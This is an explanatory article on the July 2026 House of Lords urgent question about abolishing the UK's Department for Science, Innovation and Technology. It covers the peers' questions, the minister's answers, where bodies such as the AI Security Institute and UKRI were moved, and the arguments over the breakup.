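# The House of Lords urgent question on the abolition of the UK's science and technology department, July 2026

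## The abolished department and why the question was asked in the Lords

On Tuesday 21 July 2026 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, heard an urgent question on the government's decision to abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham had become prime minister the day before and had begun breaking up the department within hours. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked how ministers had assessed the abolition and what it meant for four public bodies: the AI Safety Institute, the Sovereign AI Fund, the Government Digital Service and UK Research and Innovation. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, a junior minister in the Cabinet Office, answered. The Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026), the government whips' list of the day's business, gives the wording of the question. The exchange is often dated 22 July, which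 is the date of Computer Weekly's press report, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

Whitehall calls a transfer of duties, staff and budgets between departments a "machinery of government change". The prime minister decides on it and Parliament has no vote beforehand, so members of both Houses rely largely on questions to find out what the change will do. In the week Burnham took office, only the Lords was sitting.

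### DSIT from 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, created DSIT in February 2023. He wanted the UK to be a science and technology "superpower" by 2030, as Dunlop recalls in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Science policy had already moved between departments several times. It was in the trade and industry department in 1995, then moved to a department for universities and skills in 2007, back to the business department in 2009, to a business and energy department in 2016, and then to DSIT, according to a Chinese article on the breakup, Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026). Digital policy came from the culture department. That department had "Digital" in its title from July 2017 until February 2023, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments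 for the tech sector*, written for BCS, the chartered institute for IT.

After Labour won the July 2024 election, Peter Kyle, its first technology secretary, enlarged the department by bringing in three teams from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The teams were the Government Digital Service; the Central Digital and Data Office, which set digital strategy and standards for other departments; and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a small team building AI tools for the civil service. According to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*, the move was meant to speed up the use of technology across Whitehall and give the industry a single voice in government.

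DSIT kept growing. In June 2025 Keir Starmer, the prime minister, moved responsibility for the cyber-security of government and the public sector from the Cabinet Office to the Government Digital Service through a written statement, *Machinery of Government* (2025). In December Starmer (2025) also moved the lead on severe space weather from the energy department to DSIT. By July 2026, 12 agencies and public bodies supported DSIT, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*.

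DSIT showed little outward sign that summer that it was about to close. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records 105 questions that MPs put to Liz Kendall, by then the technology secretary, and Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary (its most senior official), about the department's work on 8 July. Kendall lost her post 12 days later.

### The four bodies in the question

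The AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Sunak's government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time the government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Labour renamed the institute in 2025, but the old name remained in common use, and Clement-Jones used it in his question.

The Sovereign AI Unit is a government team that invests in British AI companies and in the country's own AI capacity. Its money is often called the Sovereign AI Fund, the name used in the question. The Unit and the Institute belong to the same policy area, but the Institute examines models, mostly made by foreign companies, while the Unit puts public money into domestic firms.

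UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of research in the UK. It combines the research councils, which fund work in particular disciplines, with Innovate UK, which supports innovation in companies. Computer Weekly reported that Anderson put UKRI's research and development budget at £9.22 billion. AI is only part of what it funds, so UKRI's future concerned many scientists with no interest in AI policy.

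The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds the government's online services, including the GOV.UK website, and sets standards for them. By July 2026, as Dunlop points out, it also contained i.AI, which builds AI tools for civil servants. A decision about where GDS should go would therefore also affect i.AI.

Clement-Jones probably modelled this list on an open letter against abolition from two industry groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition. The letter, which Government Technology quotes, lists the same four bodies in the same order, with the same outdated name for the Institute.

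### The timetable of the abolition

The Financial Times was first to disclose that Burnham was considering the closure, on Friday 17 July, according to Huxiu. The industry letter followed on Saturday, as The Stack (2026) reported. Ingham's *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (2026), published by Business Matters shortly before nine on the morning of Monday 20 July, still described Burnham as "weighing" the plan. The idea may have started earlier, in the Cabinet Office, which had lost its digital teams to DSIT in 2024. Unnamed people familiar with the discussions told City AM that the decision began there and that Burnham's team then signed it off. Both No 10 and DSIT refused to comment.

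Burnham took office that Monday, and the abolition first showed in ministers' job titles. The government published its list of new ministers, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), at 18:15 and had updated it six times by 23:18. By then Jonathan Reynolds was Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, Lisa Nandy was Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and there was no separate secretary of state for science or technology. Those leaving included Kendall and Kyle, who had enlarged DSIT two years before. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported that Downing Street had also confirmed the merger of the business department with DSIT.

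Reynolds had been business and trade secretary from July 2024 to September 2025 and then became chief whip, the minister in charge of party discipline in the Commons, according to Enterprise Nation's *PM brings AI to cabinet as tech department merged with business*. His new brief added science and innovation to the business and trade work he already knew.

Kanishka Narayan's appointment also mattered for the question. Narayan, the MP for Vale of Glamorgan since 2024, had been a parliamentary under-secretary of state in DSIT, the lowest ministerial rank, since September 2025. Burnham made him a minister of state, one rank higher, with the title Minister for Artificial Intelligence and an invitation to attend Cabinet. Enterprise Nation notes that no AI minister had attended before. A minister who attends Cabinet ranks below the secretaries of state who run departments. In the appointments list,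 Bridget Phillipson, the equalities minister, is "a full member of Cabinet", whereas Narayan "will attend".

Late on 20 July, *Ministerial Appointments* listed Narayan as working jointly in the Cabinet Office and the culture department. By 22:41 on 21 July, the evening after the Lords exchange, the updated list had replaced the culture department with Reynolds's business department. Neither version gives a reason. A change of this size in a day suggests that ministers were still deciding how to divide AI work while peers were asking about it.

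The future home of GDS was also still unclear at midday on 21 July, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, formally announced the changes that afternoon in a written statement on Burnham's behalf, as Markson reports in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026). Earlier prime ministers had usually announced such changes in their own name, as Starmer did in 2025. But a minister can make a written statement to the Lords only while the House is sitting, and with MPs away, the Lords was the only House where the government could make one.

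### Who received what

The government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, on 22 July, the day after the question. Under it, DSIT's duties go to the enlarged business department (BIST), the culture department (DCMS), which regains its digital duties, and the centre of government, meaning the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office. Burnham was also regrouping the centre into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which is why some reports place the AI Security Institute in that office while the fact sheet places it in the Cabinet Office.

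The fact sheet does not mention UKRI or the Sovereign AI Unit. For those two the best evidence is Anderson's answer in the Lords.

| Body or duty | Destination | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Centre of government | Fact sheet |
| AI adoption in the public sector | Centre of government | Fact sheet |
| AI Security Institute | Centre of government | Fact sheet; Anderson, in Computer Weekly |
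| Science and innovation policy | BIST | Fact sheet |
| UKRI | BIST | Anderson, in Computer Weekly |
| Sovereign AI Unit | BIST | Anderson, in Computer Weekly |
| Government Digital Service, including i.AI | DCMS | Fact sheet; Dunlop for i.AI |
| Telecoms and online safety | DCMS | Fact sheet |

The same reshuffle also moved two related duties out of the Cabinet Office. Digital identity policy went to DCMS, and the Investment Security Unit, which administers the law on screening investments for national security risks, went to BIST.

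Dunlop describes most of this as a return to the arrangements before 2023, which is right for science and digital policy but not for GDS. City AM describes GDS as "returning" to the culture department, although the same article reports that it came to DSIT from the Cabinet Office. The AI Security Institute had no earlier department to return to, since it was no older than DSIT.

The table also leaves out the teams that made up DSIT below the level of named bodies. For weeks, ministers did not confirm where each team would go. When Privacy Laws &amp; Business published *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, it was not yet known which department would sponsor the data protection regulator. On 6 August, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, was still asking the three secretaries of state whether a list of team moves in the press was accurate, as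 Markson reports in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

### Why a Private Notice Question, and why the Lords

The House of Commons rose for the summer on Thursday 16 July, four days before Burnham took office. The Lords sat until Thursday 23 July, and both Houses were due back on 1 September, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026). The Speaker of the Commons can grant MPs an urgent question, but only when the House is sitting. If the Lords had not been sitting either, no minister would have had to answer in either chamber for the first six weeks of the new arrangement. MPs could still write to ministers, who can choose when to reply. The Business and Trade Committee wrote to Reynolds on 22 July to request details of his department's remit, budget transfers and ministerial portfolios (*Letter to the Secretary of State*, 2026).

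Most of the ordinary routes in the Lords were too slow. Peers enter a ballot for oral questions four weeks ahead. Another ballot allocates one topical question on each Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. UK Parliament's *Statements, questions and motions*, a chapter of the Lords' rulebook, schedules the draw for Tuesday on the previous Friday and the draw for Wednesday at 1pm on Monday. Both had passed before the first ministerial appointments were announced on Monday evening. The only topical slot left was on Thursday, the last day before the recess, and a peer would have had to win the ballot to get it. Written questions can take 10 working days to answer.

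A Private Notice Question avoids the wait because, if it is allowed, a minister must answer it in the chamber the same day. On most days a peer submits the question in writing by noon, and the Lord Speaker, who presides over the House, decides after consultation whether it is urgent and important enough for an immediate reply. UK Parliament's *Private notice question* lists the tests: the subject must be a very recent or imminent event, matter for public policy, and have more than local or temporary significance. The House agreed in March 2010 to treat the Lord Speaker's decision as final, according to a written answer from UK Parliament. Lord Forsyth of Drumlean held the office in May 2026, as Hansard's *House of Lords* (2026) shows.

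The exchange directly follows oral questions, which on 21 July were due to begin at 14:30 and last 40 minutes. The rulebook allows 15 minutes for it. The minister's first reply should not normally exceed 75 words, which for Clement-Jones's question meant fewer than 20 for each body. Other peers may then ask supplementary questions of no more than two points each. The same chapter suggests that a ministerial statement may suit the House better when the answer is long or the Commons is not sitting, and both conditions arguably held here. An oral statement would have given peers up to 40 minutes, half of it for backbenchers. The whips' list for that day includes questions on an oral statement about local government reorganisation, but on DSIT the government offered only the written statement.

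The government also chooses who answers. Ministers answer questions only in the House to which they belong, and Burnham, Reynolds, Nandy, Narayan and Louise Haigh, the new minister for the Cabinet Office, were all MPs. Lord Vallance, DSIT's science minister, sat in the Lords but was leaving the government. Three days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that the government had made him chair of a new AI Taskforce. Anderson answered instead. She had been a Cabinet Office minister only since March, according to *Appointments* (2026), and by 23 July the updated *Ministerial Appointments* listed her in the Northern Ireland Office.

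## What peers asked and what the minister answered

Peers reached the question on DSIT at about ten past three on Tuesday 21 July, if oral questions kept to their 40 minutes. Hansard's *Lords Chamber* (2026), the official record, covers the whole exchange, including Lord Clement-Jones's question, 13 supplementary questions and Baroness Anderson's 14 replies. Press reports quote only parts of it. Hansard's heading calls the department "Science, Information and Technology" instead of "Science, Innovation and Technology", so a search for the correct name may miss the exchange.

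Two sources confirm that the question was asked on Tuesday. The Lords Whips page that includes it carries that day's date and the time 15:17:06, and City AM published its report at 16:54 the same afternoon. Peers also heard a Private Notice Question on Wednesday 22 July, when Lord Hunt of Wirral asked about steel import quotas. The Lords Whips list shows Lord Leong answering that question for the new business department.

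Two of the questioners were Labour peers like Anderson, and they were the only ones to speak in favour of the reorganisation. Her replies show their party, because members of the Lords call colleagues from their own party "my noble friend" and most other peers "the noble Lord" or "the noble Baroness".

### The opening answer

Clement-Jones asked what assessment ministers had made of abolishing DSIT and merging its functions with other departments, and what this implied for "the future operation" of the four bodies he named. "What assessment" is a standard phrase in Lords questions, and ministers usually treat it as a request for their view, not for a document.

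Anderson said that science and AI affect every area of policy and economic growth, and that the government should not see science and technology as "an isolated issue". She said the prime minister was therefore moving AI up to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which would provide "a more coherent, agile and effective government framework". She referred peers to the written statement that the Leader of the House had tabled that day. Her reply was 94 words long, over the 75-word guideline, and did not mention any of the four bodies.

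Clement-Jones, who had tabled the question, asked the first supplementary, as is customary. He said that many peers had welcomed DSIT for the focus it brought to science and technology. He regretted Lord Vallance's resignation and cited the concerns of Sir Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science. He asked what assurance Anderson could give that the focus would last, particularly on "digital sovereignty", meaning the country's control over the technology it depends on. He also asked, "Which single department will own AI safety and regulation?"

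Anderson thanked Vallance for his work and declined to discuss further appointments, "including my own". She argued that having a separate department for science and AI had led other departments not to treat them as they should. She said she had been asked about AI's impact on the Cabinet Office at least once a month, and that every minister on the Lords front bench had faced similar questions. These questions are good evidence that AI affects every department's work, but they do little to show that DSIT's existence made other departments neglect it, and she gave no example of one that had. She did not say who would be responsible for AI safety or regulation, and did not mention digital sovereignty.

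Lord Waldegrave, a Conservative who was science minister in the 1990s, then warned that the government was sending the science community "exactly the wrong signal". He argued that creating DSIT had promoted the idea that science must permeate all departments, and that breaking it up suggested the opposite. He and Anderson wanted much the same result but disagreed about whether a dedicated department helps to achieve it. Anderson called his argument "an interesting point" and replied mainly about AI, which peers had raised with her in connection with civil service pensions, national resilience and ethics. She did not address how scientists would interpret the change.

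### Where the bodies would go

Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor and crossbencher (a peer with no party allegiance), warned that a reorganisation like this takes about 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI" and equivalent to three generations of the most advanced models. He gave no source for the 12-month figure. (Computer Weekly quotes him as saying "any organisation like this", which changes the meaning.) He asked whether the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Fund could keep up their momentum during what he called an "unnecessary transition period".

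Anderson gave most of the concrete information in the exchange in her answer to Tarassenko. She acknowledged that some peers would not have had a chance to read the written statement, so she explained that the Institute would move to the centre of government, UKRI and the Sovereign AI Fund to the business department, and the Government Digital Service to the culture department. She added that UKRI's research budget would continue.

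She called the business department DBIST. The government used that abbreviation in its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, until 27 July, when it switched to BIST.

Anderson's answer told peers where each body would go, but Tarassenko had asked whether the moves would slow the work of two of them, the Institute and the Fund. Her only assurance on that point was that a dedicated AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would now attend Cabinet. Narayan might well be able to clear obstacles for the two bodies there, but Anderson gave no date for completing the transfers and described no interim arrangements. The two bodies were also going to different departments, so the government would have to manage two moves.

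A Labour peer spoke next, paying tribute to Vallance and accepting that the points made by Waldegrave and Tarassenko had "merit". The peer asked Anderson to agree that the reorganisation showed the new prime minister understood what science and technology can do, and hoped it would make science count across government. Anderson agreed and added that the new department would concentrate on new and emerging sectors as part of the government's "reindustrialisation agenda".

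The next questioner, who was not a Labour peer, was still unsure which departments would be responsible for what. He had heard that the AI minister would sit in the Cabinet Office, and some people had told him the culture department as well. He mentioned quantum computing, cyber-security and technology investment, and asked where technology would "sit as a focus for this Government".

Anderson granted that this was "a genuinely valid point" but named no department. She said the aim was to "mainstream everything". She spoke of "AI-enhanced reindustrialisation" and promised that AI, science and technology would be at the heart of "the eight industrial priority sectors", which the government's 2025 industrial strategy favours and which range from advanced manufacturing to financial services. Digital and technologies is one of the eight, so the promise leaves it largely unclear who will be responsible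 for it. Anderson also conceded that ministers often use "AI" as "shorthand for tech or science", which partly explains why she had earlier answered questions about science by talking about AI.

### Money for AI and for basic science

Lord Dixon, a Liberal Democrat, listed five areas in which a country or company can lead in AI: people, chips, models, infrastructure and deployment. He said the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion that year, and the UK as a country would spend roughly 0.3% of that. He asked whether the changes meant that the government was choosing an area where the UK had a comparative advantage, or whether it would keep trying to lead in all five.

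Anderson replied that technology would fuel economic growth, a government priority, and that growth should reach every part of the country. Her only response to the choice Dixon had put to her was that "the prioritisation of that will come in the coming days". Computer Weekly's account omits this sentence, although it is the part of her reply that bears on his question. The sentence at least implies that ministers had not yet announced their priorities when they reorganised the departments.

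Lord Krebs, a zoologist and crossbencher, said scientists were worried that funding was eroding for what he called basic discovery science, meaning research without a particular application in view. He asked for an assurance that UKRI would not "reduce further" its support for this research during the reorganisation.

In reply, Anderson gave her firmest answer on money. She assured him that UKRI's £9.22 billion for 2026-27 would continue to go into three "buckets": curiosity-driven and foundational research, research on government and societal priorities, and support for innovative companies.

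The assurance covers only UKRI's total budget for the financial year from April 2026 to March 2027. The minister did not say how much of that budget would go to curiosity-driven research, so funding for that research could shrink even if the total held steady.

The next speaker, whom City AM does not name, was "delighted" by Narayan's promotion and called him "a great Minister". But he thought the abolition of DSIT "a phenomenal waste of time", a phrase City AM used in its headline. He said it would take up three months of civil servants' time when they should be working on policy. (Tarassenko's estimate of 12 months was for the whole reorganisation.) He also thought the Government Digital Service belonged in the Cabinet Office. Anderson addressed him as "the noble Lord", which means he was not a Labour peer.

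He asked where the sovereign AI fund would sit, and Anderson repeated what she had told Tarassenko, that it would go to the business department. He also understood that the government had allocated only £100 million of the £500 million it had announced, and he asked her to guarantee the other £400 million over the next two years. Anderson replied that the government had announced the fund on 16 April and that she had "nothing to suggest that we will not be spending every penny of it". She did not give a guarantee, confirm or dispute the £100 million figure, or mention the two years.

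### Who would own AI policy

The second Labour questioner made the best case of the afternoon for placing science in the business department. The peer said that Britain is brilliant at innovation but "hopeless at adoption", and that investors overseas end up developing many British inventions. A department responsible for both research and business might keep more of that development in Britain. Anderson agreed that the changes would connect the research base directly with "commercial application and job creation". She also mentioned No 10 North, a new part of the prime minister's operation that would coordinate regional growth.

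A baroness then asked for a meeting about Northern Ireland, which she said was the only part of the UK without an AI growth zone. (The government designates these zones for data centres and helps with planning permission and electricity.) She presumed that AI "now sits within the department for business". That was true of the Sovereign AI Fund, but Anderson had opened the session by announcing that AI was moving to the centre of government. Anderson did not correct her, but offered to meet for coffee in Northern Ireland during the recess, "subject to events". She made no commitment on a growth zone.

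Another non-Labour peer, a viscount, returned to Clement-Jones's opening question. He said Narayan's seat at Cabinet gave AI "timely prominence" but removed "a good deal of clarity". He asked whether the business department, the Cabinet Office or Narayan owned AI policy. He also asked what the new AI Taskforce would do that these departments would not, and whether it was meant to develop new policies or carry out existing ones.

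Anderson's reply came closest to saying who would be responsible. She said the Cabinet Office was responsible for coordinating policy across government, and the taskforce would help with that and support the new minister. The prime minister and the First Secretary, a senior Cabinet colleague, would oversee the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, would handle operational matters. She said Narayan would "obviously have responsibility for the co-ordination and ownership of AI policy".

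Anderson answered the viscount by naming a minister, Narayan, but Clement-Jones had asked for a department. A department has its own budget, staff and accounting officer, while Narayan held a post shared between two departments that other ministers ran. Anderson did not mention regulation or say whether the taskforce would write policy or carry it out. The fact sheet published the next day gives the taskforce the job of driving the government's overall AI strategy, which suggests that it would write at least some policy.

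### Morale and the complaint about Parliament

Another peer from outside the Labour Party returned to the points Waldegrave and Krebs had made. Whatever Anderson thought, he said, the research community had reacted badly and was worried, and the government had "a big job to do" in raising morale and explaining the change. Anderson accepted this and said that Jonathan Reynolds, the new business secretary, had promised on that morning's *Today* programme on BBC Radio 4 to reach out to all parts of the science community. City AM reports that Reynolds also told the programme that science would be "at the forefront" of his department.

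The last questioner asked whether Anderson was embarrassed that peers could discuss the matter only through a Private Notice Question, which he called "a disgrace". He was almost certainly Lord Deben, a Conservative and former Cabinet minister, because a few minutes later Lord True, who leads the Conservatives in the Lords, said Deben had made this complaint "vehemently". Anderson answered that a written statement and a Private Notice Question were both normal, and that she was not embarrassed by her government but "very proud" of it. She was right about the procedure, but she did not mention that Clement-Jones, not the government, had brought the subject to the floor of the House.

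True then asked the House to hold a short debate the next day on the new government's policies. He said Vallance had been "felled with his whole department". The Liberal Democrats objected that True had not consulted the other parties in the usual way and proposed the first week of September instead. Peers debated the government's priorities and legislative plans on 3 September, according to Westminster Brief, an online archive of parliamentary proceedings.

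By then Anderson was no longer a Cabinet Office minister and had no part in running the new arrangements she had described to peers. She moved to the Northern Ireland Office on 22 July, the day after the exchange, although Westminster Brief also records her speaking that day on regulations for the infected blood compensation scheme, a Cabinet Office matter. She had already been answering for the government on Northern Ireland in May and June. Her other subjects that spring and summer included civil service pensions, procurement and the release of papers about Lord Mandelson, but not science policy.

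### Which questions received an answer

Replies in the table are judged only on what Anderson said on 21 July, not on what the government published or did afterwards. She answered five questions in full, and in each one the peer asked for her agreement, her view or a meeting.

| Questioner | What the peer asked | What Anderson replied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat), opening question | What assessment ministers had made, and what the change meant for four bodies | Reasons for the change; destinations of the four bodies only later, to Tarassenko | Partly answered |
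| Clement-Jones, supplementary | Whether the focus on science and technology would last; which single department would own AI safety and regulation | AI and science would be at the heart of government, with an AI minister attending Cabinet; no department named | Partly answered |
| Waldegrave (Conservative) | Whether the change sent scientists the wrong signal | AI should be central to every department | Not answered |
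| Tarassenko (crossbench) | Whether the AI Security Institute and Sovereign AI Fund would keep their momentum | Their destinations, and Narayan's seat at Cabinet; no timetable | Partly answered |
| Labour peer | Whether the change showed that Burnham understood science | Yes | Answered |
| Peer, not Labour | Where technology would sit | At the heart of eight priority sectors | Not answered |
| Dixon (Liberal Democrat) | Whether the UK would specialise in AI or try to lead in every area | Priorities would follow "in the coming days" | Not answered |
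| Krebs (crossbench) | Whether UKRI would protect basic science from further cuts | Reassurance, based on the total budget for 2026-27 | Partly answered |
| Peer, not Labour ("phenomenal waste of time") | Where the Sovereign AI Fund would sit; a guarantee of £400 million over two years | The business department; no reason to expect an underspend | Partly answered |
| Labour peer | Whether science belonged with business, to improve adoption | Yes | Answered |
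| Baroness, not Labour | A meeting about an AI growth zone for Northern Ireland | Yes to the meeting | Answered |
| Viscount, not Labour | Who owned AI policy; what the AI Taskforce was for | Narayan; the taskforce would help coordinate and support him | Partly answered |
| Peer, not Labour | Whether the government had work to do on researchers' morale | Yes, and Reynolds would reach out | Answered |
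| Deben (Conservative) | Whether she was embarrassed by the lack of debate | No | Answered |

### Technology in the Lords on 20 and 23 July

Peers had two other occasions that week to raise the same subjects. The Hansard Society bulletin lists an oral question on technological sovereignty and AI capabilities for Monday 20 July. Oral questions in the Lords start at 2.30pm on Mondays, and the government did not publish its first list of new ministers until that evening. A minister replying that afternoon could therefore speak only for the arrangements Burnham was about to replace.

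The longer discussion came on Thursday 23 July, in a debate on how digital and technology policy affects national sovereignty. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who founded the children's charity 5Rights Foundation, had won the debate in a ballot. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for the debate, the UK has no explicit strategy for digital sovereignty, but has tried to build its own capabilities in areas such as AI while relying on international partners for others. The speakers' list (Lords Whips, 2026) stayed open until 5pm on 21 July, so peers dissatisfied with Anderson's answers still had time to sign up. It has 21 names, including Clement-Jones's. Baroness Lloyd of Effra was listed to speak for the government. Unlike Anderson, she came from the departments concerned, and Westminster Brief describes her as a junior minister in both the old business department and DSIT.

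Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, used his speech to question the breakup in more detail than the 15 minutes on Tuesday had allowed. In *Digital and Technology Policy*, he recalled that Reynolds had described his department the day before as a "genuinely new beast". Holmes said most of the technology industry was dismayed by the loss of DSIT, and asked the minister whether they could all be wrong. He argued that the Government Digital Service would now be trying to influence other departments from inside one of them, under a departmental secretary of state. He added that one department had been responsible for both AI sovereignty and digital infrastructure, and that the government would now have to coordinate them across two.

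Holmes also saw a conflict of interest at the centre of government. He argued that if the same group both tests AI and promotes its use, the outcome is predictable and unhelpful. The fact sheet partly supports him, since it makes the Cabinet Office responsible for both the AI Security Institute and AI adoption in the public sector. Holmes implied that the Institute itself would promote adoption, but the fact sheet does not give it that task, so the conflict would arise between teams under the same ministers.

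Holmes then argued that if AI belongs to every department, the country needs an AI bill that covers the whole economy. Ministers had told the Lords in several debates and oral questions that digital technology and AI now run across all domains, and he said nobody would disagree. He added that the government was already taking a cross-sector approach in its cyber-security bill.

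## The arguments for and against breaking up the department

Few people outside the Labour Party defended the breakup. According to *Dissecting DSIT*, published by The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank for founders, "pretty much everyone" saw it as a blow to Britain's capacity to deliver technology policy. Most of the critics who went public ran technology companies, trade bodies or universities. They knew DSIT's work first-hand, which gives their warnings some weight, but they were also losing a ministry whose job included representing them in Cabinet.

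### Science and AI in every department

Baroness Anderson gave peers the government's main argument, that science and AI affect every department's work and a separate ministry lets the others neglect them. Ingham reports that, before Burnham took office, a Labour source told the Financial Times that the subject "needs to be mainstreamed" and that DSIT had "not been firing on all cylinders".

The argument is most persuasive when applied to AI. A health minister deciding how hospitals should use AI needs people in the health department who understand it, and cannot hand the decision to a science minister who does not run hospitals.

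Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, accepted this aim but objected to the method. In *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, Trendall (2026) quotes her as calling the ambition to embed science and technology across the economy "a good one". She said that splitting DSIT's work between three departments could fragment it, and that those departments "may lack capacity" to give it the attention it needs.

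The government's argument that every department should take science and AI seriously also has a gap. To achieve that, a reorganisation has to change what happens in health, defence, education and other departments. This one divided DSIT's duties between three places and gave the other departments nothing new to do. The Cabinet Office's new responsibility for AI adoption across the public sector fits the argument best, because the Cabinet Office already coordinates the other departments. But Burnham could have moved that duty without closing DSIT.

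John Redwood, a Conservative peer and former Cabinet minister, welcomed the closure for different reasons, though only with "one cheer". In his late July blog post *The abolition of a department*, he noted that scientists from the Government Office for Science already work across departments as needed. If so, other departments could get scientific advice while DSIT existed and still can. That weakens both Anderson's claim that DSIT's existence led them to neglect science and the fear that no one will speak for science without it.

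The Labour source's complaint about DSIT's performance had some support. Atif Syed, founder of the robotics company Wootzano, said the department needed "a serious overhaul", and the MP Peter Fortune, who wanted to keep it, conceded that it "does need focus". Redwood struggled to name anything DSIT had achieved. He had asked a Lords minister what the government was gaining from a £3 billion programme to introduce AI into its own work, and received no reply. This is weak evidence, because he admitted he was only presuming that the minister had no briefing.

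The Spectator's *Burnham’s AI shakeup is a shambles* (2026) was much more favourable to DSIT, calling it "well on the way to becoming a rare government success". It credited the department with the Sovereign AI Fund, support for the country's largest supercomputer, and the AI Security Institute. It said American officials had turned to the Institute when they needed tests of Mythos, a high-risk model from the US company Anthropic.

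Redwood asked whether AI had made government more efficient, while The Spectator looked at research, testing and investment. DSIT may have done well in those areas and poorly at digital government, where the evidence against it is firmer. Onwurah's committee had recently reported that delivery of the government's 2025 plan for digital services was "hamstrung". But the committee blamed shifting priorities and the delays that followed the transfer of GDS to DSIT in 2024, so the failure is a poor argument for reorganising again.

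### The letter from techUK and the Startup Coalition

techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for new companies, argued for keeping DSIT in an open letter. Ingham quotes most of it. Dom Hallas signed the letter for the Startup Coalition. Ingham names techUK's chief executive as Julian Harris, but Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* names him as Julian David.

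The two groups wrote that DSIT worked because it brought researchers, AI practitioners, innovators and policymakers together. They called it "a single front door" for the industry, with a minister who could champion technology in Cabinet. They argued that breaking up the work of the Institute, the Fund, GDS and UKRI would "slow momentum" and send "a terrible signal" to a sector growing 10% a year. They supported Burnham's aim of spreading growth to every part of the country, and asked him to "strengthen tech leadership at the heart of government, not dismantle it". Technology leaders in the north of England, where Burnham had been a mayor, also feared a loss of focus, according to Prolific North's *‘Wrong move at the wrong time’*.

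How much a single point of contact matters to a company depends on what it wants from government. An AI start-up looking for a research grant and public investment can still go to one department, because UKRI and the Sovereign AI Unit both moved to BIST. It can also raise trade and company law there, which it could not do at DSIT. A firm that wants to know what rules will apply to its product is worse off, because it may have to ask both the centre of government, which now handles AI policy, and DCMS, which handles online safety.

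The letter was also a response to an earlier version of the plan, reported by the Financial Times, in which DSIT's work would go to the business and culture departments. The two groups wrote it before Burnham moved AI policy to the centre of government and invited Kanishka Narayan to Cabinet. Those decisions partly provided the stronger leadership the groups had asked for, although Burnham also dismantled the department, which they had warned against.

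Their point about signals is harder to assess. The Spectator agreed, arguing that a dedicated department had signalled to entrepreneurs and foreign investors that Britain was serious about technology. The magazine compared DSIT with Tech City, a partnership between government and business that David Cameron set up as prime minister, which it said had attracted attention and had a multiplier effect. Neither the magazine nor the letter offered evidence that any investor had made a decision because DSIT existed. The sector's 10% growth happened while DSIT existed, but that does not show that DSIT caused it.

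### Research beside business and trade

Jonathan Reynolds, the new business secretary, made a more practical argument than Anderson's. He told BBC Radio 4 that combining research with business and trade would improve the commercialisation of British innovation, according to City AM. He now oversees UKRI's grants, the Sovereign AI Unit's investments, trade policy and the screening of investments for national security risks. A minister with all of these responsibilities can in principle follow an invention from the laboratory to the export market and see where British firms run out of money or sell to a foreign buyer.

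Some of the plan's opponents wanted the same result. Barney Hussey-Yeo, who founded the financial app Cleo, said that turning Britain's scientific strength into economic power was "DSIT's job" and would be his obsession if he were prime minister. In UKTN's *UK tech industry warns Burnham against scrapping DSIT* (2026), he named DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, as the country's biggest success since the global financial crisis, and said he wanted more companies like it to grow and list their shares in the UK. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so DeepMind is also an example of the problem Reynolds says he wants to solve.

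Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told City AM that science, AI and innovation would have to compete for the business secretary's attention with "workers' rights, steel and industrial strategy", and that science was "just not going to get a look-in". Hallas made a similar point about technology. One of the business department's ministers answered an urgent question on steel in its first week, which gives their argument slight support. Reynolds promised to put science "at the forefront", but that is a statement of intent, and ministers with several priorities tend to promise the same for each.

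Business departments held the science brief from 2009 until 2023, and that record is a better test than either man's prediction. Science still received attention in those years, including the creation of UKRI in 2018, so Johnson's forecast looks too gloomy. But the record does not help Reynolds much either. If putting research next to business were enough to turn British inventions into British products, he should have had less of a problem left to solve. He could fairly answer that trade had its own department from 2016, and that this merger brings research, business and trade together.

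Being close to business has fewer obvious benefits for research with no product in view. A former ministerial adviser saw the closure as a sign that the new government wanted a "fresh start" on science funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026). People who think the present system works badly may welcome that. But Lord Krebs had told the minister the day before that scientists already feared for basic research, and they had reason to want to know what the redesign would be before supporting it.

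### AI policy close to the prime minister

The argument for moving AI policy to the centre of government is that officials there would have more authority over other departments. A technology secretary can only ask the health or defence secretary to adopt a policy, while the prime minister can require it, and officials who work for the prime minister share some of that authority. Because AI affects every department, this may be more valuable than having a separate ministry.

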